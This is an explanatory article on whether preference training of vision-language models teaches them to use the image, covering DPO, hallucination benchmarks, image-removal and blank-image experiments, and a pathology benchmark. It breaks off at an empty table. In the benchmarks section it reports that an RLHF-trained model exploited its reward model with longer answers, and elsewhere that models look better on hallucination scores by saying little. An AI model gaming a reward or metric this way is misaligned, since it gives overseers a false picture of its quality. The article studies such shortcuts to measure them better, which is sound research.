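# When preference training of vision-language models ignores the image

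## What is preference training on images and text meant to teach?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. In preference training, a late stage of making a VLM, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, have people or another model mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the VLM to favour answers like the marked ones. The usual aim is to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support.

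For preference training on images and text to work, the model has to learn which answers fit which pictures. It could instead learn which answers sound better in general, which is easier. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to worry about this when they deleted the images from the training pairs and got about the same benefit on one benchmark. How surprising that result is depends on what the training should have taught, which in turn depends on how the image enters the model and the loss.

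### How an image gets into a language model

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is an open model from 2023 whose successors appear in many of the experiments on this problem. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, describes a simple design. A vision encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. A projector, which was a single trainable matrix in the first version, then converts these features into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these "visual tokens" along with the question and writes its response one token at a time. Later versions use a small neural network as the projector, but the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still treats the arrangement as a basic template for the field.

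Two stages of training come before any preference data. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes them for LLaVA. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train the projector on images with captions. Then they train the projector and the language model together on triplets of image, question and answer. This second stage uses little data compared with text-only training. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, contrast LLaVA's 150,000 synthetic dialogues with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only collection. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object locations, and some do not match the pictures.

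Write $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the response, with $y_t$ as its $t$-th token. The model's probability for a whole response is then a product over tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid m, q) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t}).$$

Each token in the answer can depend on the image, the question and the words already written. The formula does not fix how much each contributes. A model that gave the visual tokens no weight would still satisfy the formula and write fluent answers.

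### Hallucination and the language prior

The problem is older than today's VLMs. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the captioning system, mentioned at least one object that was not in the image. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image had no fork. To trace such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words. For this caption, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". The systems that hallucinated more also made errors more like the text model's predictions.

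A VLM's language prior is the answer it would give from the question alone, without the image. This prior is often right (for example, plates of food usually come with forks), so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the image. An answer is grounded when it follows from what the image contains, so that the answer would change if the relevant facts in the image changed.

Sun and colleagues extended the term "hallucination" from objects to attributes, relations, surroundings and anything else in a description that is unfaithful to the image. In one of their examples, LLaVA was asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry and answered yes, but the photo shows toast with no jam. In another, LLaVA said a fire hydrant's yellow cap was red. Red is a reasonable guess for a hydrant, but one example isn't enough to establish that the model was guessing.

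The 2018 study also included captioning systems that had been further trained with reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones. In one system, TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalises such objects too little. If so, training on a score that mostly reflects the text made the captions less accurate about the pictures even as the score improved.

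### One training pair

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human preferences on image-based conversations for about $3,000. They told annotators to choose the response with less hallucination, and to choose the more helpful one only when neither response hallucinated.

One worked example for annotators pairs a photo of a crowded city street with the question "What do you see happening in this image?" The first response describes shoppers passing an Apple store and adds a car, a truck and dense traffic. The second describes a busy commercial street, possibly in Hong Kong, where a man is holding an umbrella. The label favours the second response because there are no vehicles in the photo. There is no umbrella either, so the preferred response also contains a false statement, and the label means only that it is less wrong than the first.

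In the usual notation, the photo is $m$, the question is $q$, the second response is $y_w$ (chosen) and the first is $y_l$ (rejected). One image with two responses is called a response pair. This pair is well suited to teaching a model to look at the image, because both descriptions are plausible as text. Cars and umbrellas both belong on a city street, and nobody could check the stated reason for the label without seeing the photo.

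Another example in the same instructions is about what a beginner skier should be careful of. Both responses are true to the photo, and the more helpful one is labeled as preferred. This kind of label carries less information about the image, but Sun and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds, so its score mixed accuracy about the image with general helpfulness.

### Direct Preference Optimization

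That reward model was part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit the reward model to the preferences and then train the VLM to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed for text models that a single loss can replace both steps. Wang and colleagues found the problem with images when using this method, known as DPO.

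Let $x$ be the input and suppose that annotators' choices reflect a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training. It maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart their output probabilities are. The solution has a closed form:

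$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The partition function $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. It runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

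$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which anyone with the two models can compute. The second is hard to compute, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that $Z$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in the Bradley-Terry formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.

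For a VLM the input is the image together with the question. Wang and colleagues write the multimodal loss for one pair by adding $m$ as a condition throughout:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The term $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ cancels as before because both responses answer the same question about the same image. It generally would not cancel if the images were different.

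At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become about 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The gradient pushes the likelihood of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it pushes harder on pairs where $y_l$ still has the higher implicit reward.

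### What the margin should do

The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward,

$$M(m) = \hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m,q,y_l).$$

After training, the margin $M(m)$ should be positive for the photo of the street. Suppose we then replace the photo with a second image $m'$, which shows a street full of cars and trucks and no umbrella, but keep the question and both responses. The response that mentions traffic is now the better description, so the margin should shrink or turn negative. The training is meant to produce a preference between responses that changes when the facts in the image change.

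If the margin stays the same whatever the image, the model has what Wang and colleagues call an unconditional preference. Its output probabilities can still be quite sensitive to the image. If swapping $m$ for $m'$ lowers both implicit rewards by the same amount, for example, the model's outputs have changed but $M$ has not. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally, for DPO, that two reward functions yield the same preferences between responses if their difference depends only on the input. The test is therefore whether changing the image changes one response's implicit reward relative to the other's.

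### The benchmarks

The experiments report their results on a handful of tests, and these differ in how much they reveal about use of the image.

MMHalBench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions about images, spread over eight types such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. In the original set-up, it is given a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer, but not the image itself. A rating below 3 means the answer contains a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such answers. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 and human judges agreed in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. With only 96 questions, each one changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little. Sun and colleagues also warn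 that evasive answers can score well. An answer that says almost nothing and makes no error earns a 3, while the best average in the original comparison was 2.53.

The same work shows why a separate test for hallucination is useful. Ordinary RLHF with the larger reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, but left its score on MMHalBench, the hallucination test, at 1.8. The paper attributes this to the model exploiting the reward model by giving longer answers. When the reward model received captions and other true information about the image, and penalties were added for length and wrong answers, the MMHalBench score rose to 2.1.

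Object HalBench has the model describe images in detail and counts objects that are not there. It uses the two CHAIR scores (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) from Rohrbach and colleagues:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{responses with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all responses}}.$$

The original $\text{CHAIR}_s$ counted sentences because a caption was one sentence. Wang and colleagues run the benchmark on 300 instances with eight different prompts. Lower is better on both scores, but a model can lower them by mentioning less. CHAIR is still used, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

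*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 1,004 images that needs no language model as judge. Its first part scores image descriptions on an object-level CHAIR score, the share of responses with any hallucination, and "Cog", the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of things a model is likely to imagine in that scene. It also measures coverage, the share of the objects present that the response mentions, which helps identify a model that hallucinates less only because it says less. The second part asks yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. On questions where the right answer was "no", eight of the nine models in the original test had lower recall than precision, a sign that they leaned towards "yes".

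*HallusionBench* (2023) has 1,129 questions on 346 figures, arranged in 455 control pairs, and is meant to separate errors that come from prior knowledge from errors in seeing. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that some of the images are edited so that a true claim can be checked against a falsified variant. Scoring related questions as a group is much harsher than scoring each answer separately. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which got 41.7% of individual answers right but had a question-level accuracy of 3.95%.

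*NaturalBench* (2024) takes the pairing furthest, giving each question two natural photographs with different correct answers. A model that answers from the question alone and gives the same reply twice must get one of them wrong. People scored above 90% on the set's 10,000 human-verified samples, and the 2024 models, including GPT-4o, were 50 to 70% behind. Many of the models often chose the same answer for both photographs. A description benchmark such as Object HalBench cannot detect this directly, because it checks each response against only one image, and a response based on the model's prior expectations passes if it happens to match that image.

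## Do the gains survive when the images are removed from training?

Wang and colleagues trained one small model twice on the same preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, so adding the images brought no further measurable gain on that benchmark. Training without images cannot teach a model which response fits which picture, so the second version must have learned from the text.

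### The experiment

The model was Bunny-v1.0-3B, which has about three billion parameters and joins an image encoder called SigLIP to a small language model called Phi-2. For the preference data, Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a collection of 80,000 preferences between answers from twelve VLMs. In the ordinary run they minimised the multimodal DPO loss. In the other run, which they call DPO (No Image), they dropped $m$ from every term, so that the model had to maximise

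$$\sigma\big(r(q,y_w) - r(q,y_l)\big).$$

The labels stayed the same, although they had depended on the image as well as the question. With the earlier photo of the crowded street, a model trained without images would still learn to favour the response that mentions the umbrella over the one that mentions traffic. But it could not learn that the photo contains no cars, so it would have to rely on something in the wording, such as the hedge about Hong Kong.

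Wang and colleagues describe the no-image score as similar to the ordinary DPO score, or even slightly better, but they show it only in a chart and don't state the number. They conclude that DPO can learn an unconditional preference, and that the trained model may then ignore the image more often when it answers. The experiment does not establish the second claim, because a model can learn nothing from the images in its preference data and still use the image at test time, as it learned to do in earlier stages of training.

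The evidence is also limited to one small model, one set of preference pairs and one small benchmark. There is no reported spread over random seeds, so either version might have scored higher in another pair of runs.

### How much was there to lose?

Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, or about 16 rating points over 96 questions. The hallucination rate fell from 58% to 56%, or about two questions. If the images had contributed to a large gain, removing them from training should have produced a visible drop, but this gain was so small that losing it would have changed the scores little.

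The gain looks even more fragile when broken down by question type. MMHalBench has twelve questions of each type, and Bunny's average on questions about the surroundings rose from 2.25 to 4.25, a total of 24 rating points. The other seven types together lost about 8 points. Averages fell from 3.92 to 3.25 on attributes and from 2.17 to 1.42 on comparisons, and did not change on relations or overall descriptions. So the whole net improvement comes from the twelve questions about surroundings. Wang and colleagues give no breakdown for the no-image version, so it is unclear whether it improved on the same twelve.

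Equal scores could also mean that both versions learned something useful but generic, such as caution. Since an evasive answer without errors earns a 3, turning eight answers rated 1 into cautious ones would add 16 points, about as much as DPO gained. A model could learn this caution with or without images. The preference would still be unconditional, but it would be helpful, and the model would not have to stop using images to learn it.

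Another possibility is that the two versions learned different things but ended up with similar average scores. The version trained with images might have become better at reading some pictures and worse at something else. An overall score is not enough to tell whether this happened or both versions learned the same text-only lesson.

### False premises and more data

Wang and colleagues support their reading with other results from ordinary DPO, including one on questions with a false premise. These questions ask about something the image does not contain or describe the image wrongly. Their text gives little sign of the error, so a model usually has to check the image to notice it. Bunny scored 0.83 on these questions before DPO and 1.50 after it. In the examples Wang and colleagues give, the DPO-trained model often accepts the question's description and answers as if it were true. When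 they trained Bunny on the same preference pairs and also trained it to compare images, it scored 4.17, so the low score was not a limit of the model.

This is consistent with training that ignores the image. It does not suggest that DPO made the problem worse, because the model was weaker on these questions before DPO.

Ordinary DPO did not improve the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B on MMHalBench. The model's score fell from 2.19 to 2.14, and its hallucination rate rose from 57% to 65%, or roughly eight more questions with hallucinated answers. Wang and colleagues do not report a no-image run for this model.

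They also trained Bunny on different amounts of preference data and found that ordinary DPO did not improve as the number of pairs grew. More pictures should help if the model is learning to match responses to them, whereas a simple habit of wording may take only a few thousand examples to learn. Noisy labels could also produce this plateau, though. A looser comparison in the same paper points the other way. Another VLM, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored 2.89 on MMHalBench before DPO and 3.01 after DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs, and the share of its image descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.0% to 25.3%. The model and the amount of data both differ from the Bunny runs, so this does not refute the plateau, but it shows that DPO on Silkie can reduce hallucination.

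### Where ordinary DPO does help

MMHalBench may have been an unlucky choice for the removal test, since ordinary DPO often has little effect on its results even with the images. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6 and Muffin on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset in which each chosen response is a corrected version of a rejected response that contains hallucinations. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5. Each cell gives the value before and after ordinary DPO. The last three columns give the rate of responses with a hallucination, so lower is better.

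| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench rate | Object HalBench rate | AMBER rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | 2.11 → 2.28 | 58% → 56% | 43.0% → 44.3% | 64.9% → 58.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 2.19 → 2.14 | 57% → 65% | 54.7% → 49.0% | 34.7% → 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 2.75 → 2.73 | 42.7% → 43.8% | 14.1% → 11.0% | 48.6% → 38.9% |
| Muffin, 13B | 2.4 → 2.5 | 60.4% → 52.1% | 21.5% → 13.1% | 32.1% → 26.5% |

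On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell for all four models, although the change for LLaVA-1.5 was negligible. For LLaVA-1.6 it fell by almost ten points while the share of real objects that the model mentioned stayed at 61.0%, so the model did not improve by leaving out objects that were in the picture. Training on text alone could still explain some of the drop, because a model could learn from it to stop adding objects that are often wrongly included in descriptions of such scenes.

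LLaVA-1.6 also improved on HallusionBench, which is meant to catch answers based on prior knowledge. The model's accuracy on single questions rose from 51.6% to 56.6%, and its accuracy on the stricter question-pair measure rose from 15.8% to 22.2%. These gains are harder to attribute to a change of style.

Ordinary DPO also beat the base models in *Re-Align* (2025), which built its preference pairs using image retrieval and tested two LLaVA models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a larger effect in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*. Before training, 53.6% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object. Training on RLHF-V response pairs, with an added term to keep the chosen response likely, reduced this to 21.9%. Adding a loss that compared images reduced it further, to 13.4%. Training on response pairs therefore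 produced about four fifths of the total reduction.

A gain of that size would be a much better test of whether the images matter. If the same training without images also lowered the rate from 53.6% to about 22%, that would be far stronger evidence that the training ignores the images than Bunny's 0.17 points. If most of the gain disappeared, the Bunny result would seem specific to its data or benchmark. Wang and colleagues report results for their no-image run only on MMHalBench.

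### Distorted images and internal representations

Other researchers left the images in the preference data and looked for signs that the trained model ignored them. Jiang and colleagues tested a preference-trained LLaVA-1.5 on 100 images and on copies degraded with severe noise, and performance differed by only 9%. They also looked at the model's attention, a measure of how much weight it gives to each visual token, and found that it focused mainly on the surroundings instead of the object in the question. They concluded that the model tends to memorise preferred text.

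The small gap suggests that the model could give many of its preferred answers without a clear view of the picture. But Jiang and colleagues report no comparable figure for LLaVA-1.5 before preference training, so we cannot tell whether the training caused the insensitivity or the model already had it. Noise may also leave enough of an image to answer an easy question. The attention result is weaker evidence, because an object's surroundings can help to identify it, and the attention weight on a token does not determine how much that token changes the answer.

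*Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026) reports a different result for satellite and radar images. Two annotators rated 120 outputs without knowing whether the model had received the image. They judged 89.3% of outputs physically plausible when it had and 32.1% when it had not. These rates were the same before and after DPO, so by this measure DPO did not change how much the model depended on the image. The sample covers only 30 scenes from a specialised field, where a model has less chance of guessing what an image contains.

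Fu and colleagues examined how LLaVA-1.6 represented 150 images, each paired with a correct description and a hallucinated one. They recorded the vector that its language model produced at the last token of each image and description, then plotted these vectors along the three directions in which they varied most. They argue that in a well-aligned model, an image should lie close to its correct description and further from the hallucinated one. In the plots, the images were still separated from their descriptions after DPO, and the correct and hallucinated descriptions were still hard to tell apart.

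Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar plot in *PEA-DPO*, using 200 samples to compare original images with copies that lacked the key visual content. The two groups largely overlapped for both a base LLaVA model and its DPO-trained version. This suggests that DPO failed to repair an existing insensitivity rather than causing it.

Neither plot shows that a model cannot tell the items apart, because a language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions and a difference that matters for the answer may not show up in a plot of two or three. The plot for the DPO-trained LLaVA-1.6 looked poor, yet that model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell by almost ten points.

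### Removing images from the training of newer models

No one appears to have published a repetition of the DPO experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest results come from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning for questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Because no annotator compares responses and the model learns from its own answers, the results apply to DPO only by analogy.

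In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained it with the real diagrams, text descriptions of them, plain gray canvases or no images, using three random seeds for each condition. They then tested all the models with real diagrams. The base model's accuracy was 0.175. Training with real diagrams added 0.238, text descriptions 0.171, no images 0.137 and gray canvases 0.125. So training without visual information kept a little more than half of the gain. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training with gray canvases kept 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

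Better formatting could explain the gains, since a model can score higher just by writing its answer where the checking program will find it. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 497 questions where the base model already gave an answer the program could read. The runs without visual information still kept 51% to 54% of the gain.

When the trained models were tested without diagrams, the gains almost vanished. Ordinary training added only 0.036 over the base model, also tested without diagrams, and gray-canvas training added 0.032. The models trained on gray canvases had improved at problems with diagrams, but almost all of that improvement depended on seeing the diagrams at test time. So even if Bunny learned nothing from the images in its preference data, the trained model may still have used the images on MMHalBench.

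Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, found much the same with GRPO on Geometry3K. In one run they made every training image blank, and in another, an added test, they swapped each image for a random one from the dataset. With blank images, accuracy on normal test problems rose from early in training. With mismatched images, it dipped slightly at first and then rose substantially. For the 3B model, ordinary training still gave the best average across benchmarks, but in some cases the corrupted training matched or beat it. Their explanation is that a model without the right diagram invents one, and some of the invented solutions happen to reach the correct answer. The reward depends on the final answer and its format, so training reinforces these solutions along with whatever sound reasoning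 they contain.

Training on text alone can have a similar effect. *Magistral* (2025) applied reinforcement learning on text-only data to two Mistral models that could already take images. Scores rose by 5% to 70% on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images, and by 12% to 52.1% on a harder version in the MMMU-Pro series. The largest improvements were on scientific questions that need reasoning in text. Scores on an image benchmark can evidently improve through a general skill that has little to do with seeing.

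Training without images fails on some tasks. Ye and colleagues built plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with a copy that differed in one fact. In some pairs, the lowest point had moved sideways, which changed the answer. Without the image, a 7-billion-parameter model answered these training questions correctly only about 0.3% of the time. Training with the plots raised its accuracy on new, denser plots from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training for 30 steps with gray canvases instead of plots produced essentially no gain on real plots in any of the four seeds.

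Both cases used GRPO, but they differed in whether the model could earn its reward without the image. The Bunny result may likewise be due as much to the Silkie pairs as to DPO. If the wording of two responses is usually enough to predict which one the annotators preferred, the model loses very little when the images are deleted.

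## How can one measure whether a model uses the image?

To find out whether a finished model uses images, researchers change the images at test time. They can blank the image or swap in one with a different correct answer. With a swap, they can give credit only when the model is right about both images. Wang and colleagues were testing where the benefit of training came from when they deleted the images from Bunny's preference pairs.

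### Why accuracy and hallucination scores are not enough

POPE is a widely used test of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model. This lowered the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. An all-black image reduced both to 50%, which is chance, so the models were using the photos. A rough impression of the scene may be enough for most of the questions, and the remaining tokens may repeat much of what the deleted ones contained. Models can therefore reach high accuracy on POPE with very different amounts of visual detail.

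Hallucination scores can be even more misleading. Lan and colleagues also ran AMBER's description task with black images. InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B scored 0.0, the best possible score, on both CHAIR and the share of responses with a hallucination, but their coverage was also 0.0. Qwen3-VL-32B's hallucination rate fell from 26.9% with the real photos to 5.1% with black images, while its coverage fell from 37.6% to 0.4%. Saying little is reasonable when the image is black, but on hallucination rate alone these models look better without a picture than with one. Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, hallucinated in 99.9% of its responses to black images.

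Accuracy is also misleading when the wording of the questions gives away the answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. So a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

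### Blanking the image at test time

A model's blind score is its accuracy when the image is missing or blank. If a model gets 80% of questions right with the images and 50% without them, at least 30 of every 100 questions are ones it gets right only with the image. A gap like this proves that the model uses the images for something.

The drop in accuracy when the image is removed varies greatly between benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. But *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on its basic questions. A high score without images may therefore be due more to the questions than to the model.

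The 70% to 80% figure also isn't corrected for chance. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with the images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts don't fully support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

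Blind scores also depend on how a model reacts to a missing image. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was simply given the question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found no readable choice in 20.5% of InternVL3-8B's blind answers and 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's. If a researcher marks these answers as wrong, a model that declines to guess seems to depend more on the image than one that guesses freely.

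Comparing results with and without the image on individual questions is of limited help. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen because they seem to need the image. On 303 of them, or 20.2%, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without it. But when the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, ties still occurred 17.0% of the time, so chance could explain all but about 3 of the 20 percentage points. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three answered correctly without it on only 26.

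Even a perfect blind test cannot always show whether a model uses the image. A model that gives the same correct answer with and without the photo may have checked the photo when it was available, or it may have relied on its prior both times. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the response alone cannot show which happened. Telling the two apart requires a photo that contradicts the prior.

### Swapping in an image with a different answer

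Lan and colleagues took POPE photos that contained the object in the question and used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated, which made "no" the correct answer for all 117 edited photos. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for 63% of them and Qwen3-VL-4B for 27%, with four other models in between. The six models had answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the unedited photos, so replacing the object changed many answers.

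The language prior alone doesn't explain the remaining errors, because the models leaned further towards "yes" on the edited photos than on black images, where they had only the question to go on. The extra lean probably came from the rest of the scene. A baseball field, for instance, makes a baseball glove likely even after someone has erased the glove. A model can therefore fail this test while relying heavily on the wrong part of the image.

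A changed answer is also ambiguous. It means that something in the image affected the answer, but not necessarily the relevant fact, because editing can leave visible traces and two unedited photos usually differ in many other ways. To show that the relevant fact was responsible, we have to check that the answers moved in the right direction.

### Scoring both images together

*NaturalBench* tests whether a model uses the image by asking the same two questions about each photograph in a pair of natural photographs. Group accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets all four answers right. Random guessing would score 6.3%, and a model that always answers a question the same way for both photographs would score zero.

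The stricter scoring lowers results considerably. GPT-4o got 81.6% of single answers right, but it answered a question correctly for both photos only 64.4% of the time, and its group accuracy was 39.6%. People reached a group accuracy of 92.1%, and the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, reached 55.1%. The questions are also hard to answer by learning patterns in the text. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the questions and answers without the photos stayed at chance, although the same kind of training had raised its scores well above chance on six older benchmarks.

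High group accuracy is strong evidence that a model uses the images, but low group accuracy does not show that it ignores them, because the model's probabilities can differ between two photos while its answer stays the same. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the photo where "yes" is correct and 0.6 for the other. The probability is higher for the correct photo, as it should be, but the model answers "yes" to both. In the notation of the preference margin, $M(m)$ is greater than $M(m')$ but both are positive.

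The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered a question correctly for both photos 38.6% of the time. The researchers then adjusted its decision threshold for each question so that it had to give different answers to the two photos and only had to determine which answer belonged to which photo. It was right 86.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. This suggests that many of its original errors came from favouring certain answers, such as "yes". The adjustment uses information that a model would not have in ordinary use, so the 86.2% measures how well the model can tell the photos apart, not how well it answers questions.

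### A test on lymph-node slides

Pathology is a hard case for all of these tests because slides are enormous, findings are often subtle, and a doctor can infer a lot from how common each finding is. In the September preprint *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with 129 lymph-node slides from the CAMELYON16 collection. They asked 17 models about metastasis, the spread of cancer, under three conditions: with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with only the region that human experts had marked as the lesion.

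The marked region matters because a whole slide can contain billions of pixels, and a model could easily miss a small tumour in it. If missing the tumour were the only problem, showing the model the marked region should help. Most of the models instead gave identical predictions in all three conditions. These included models built for whole slides, models tuned with reinforcement learning, and systems that examine a slide in several steps.

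Identical predictions are better evidence than equal averages, which can hide errors that cancel out. But the model may either ignore the tissue or process it, fail to interpret it and give a default answer. In the second case, it may need a better image encoder, while a model that ignores tissue it could interpret needs different training.

### The CleanSlide benchmark

Zhang and colleagues then built CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides covering 32 types of cancer. The slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that also holds the pathology reports. No patient or contributing institution appears in both the training and test sets, because a model could otherwise recognise a hospital by its staining. This overlap was severe in older pathology benchmarks, and one public training set covered 92.3% of the cases in a popular test.

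They also checked whether the text revealed the answers. One question originally asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation", which almost states the correct answer, G2, so they removed the phrase. After the repairs, 8.5% of questions still had a clue of this kind. The correct option was the longest in 25.0% of questions, about the rate expected by chance with four options.

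A text-only model, Qwen3-32B, could still answer 41% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept these questions because they think much of this score reflects legitimate medical knowledge. If a question names the cancer, a pathologist has some idea, before looking at the slide, of whether necrosis is likely. A model should know this too, but it should change its answer when the slide shows otherwise.

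For their main measure, however, they wanted questions that can't be answered from general knowledge alone. They asked three general-purpose VLMs to answer each test question without the slide and kept the 13,717 of 28,923 questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The results below are for this set.

### Evidence-weighted accuracy

Subtracting the blind score from the accuracy with the slide gives the raw gain. A gain of five points means more when a model starts at 90% than when it starts at 30%, because less room remains for improvement. Evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA) therefore divides the gain by the remaining room, then multiplies the result by accuracy so that a model cannot score well while being mostly wrong:

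$$\text{EWA} = \text{Acc}_{\text{image}} \times \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}\right).$$

SlideChat, a published model for whole slides, scored 44.72% with the slide and 41.01% with a blank. Its EWA is

$$0.4472 \times \frac{0.4472 - 0.4101}{1 - 0.4101} = 0.4472 \times 0.0629 \approx 2.81\%.$$

The slide improved SlideChat's accuracy by 3.71 points, which is about 6% of the possible improvement. The 2.81% is an index for comparing models, not the share of answers that came from the slide, and it has no simple meaning by itself.

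The table shows eight of the twelve published models that Zhang and colleagues tested on CleanSlide. The gains are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | With slide (%) | Blind (%) | Gain (points) | EWA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
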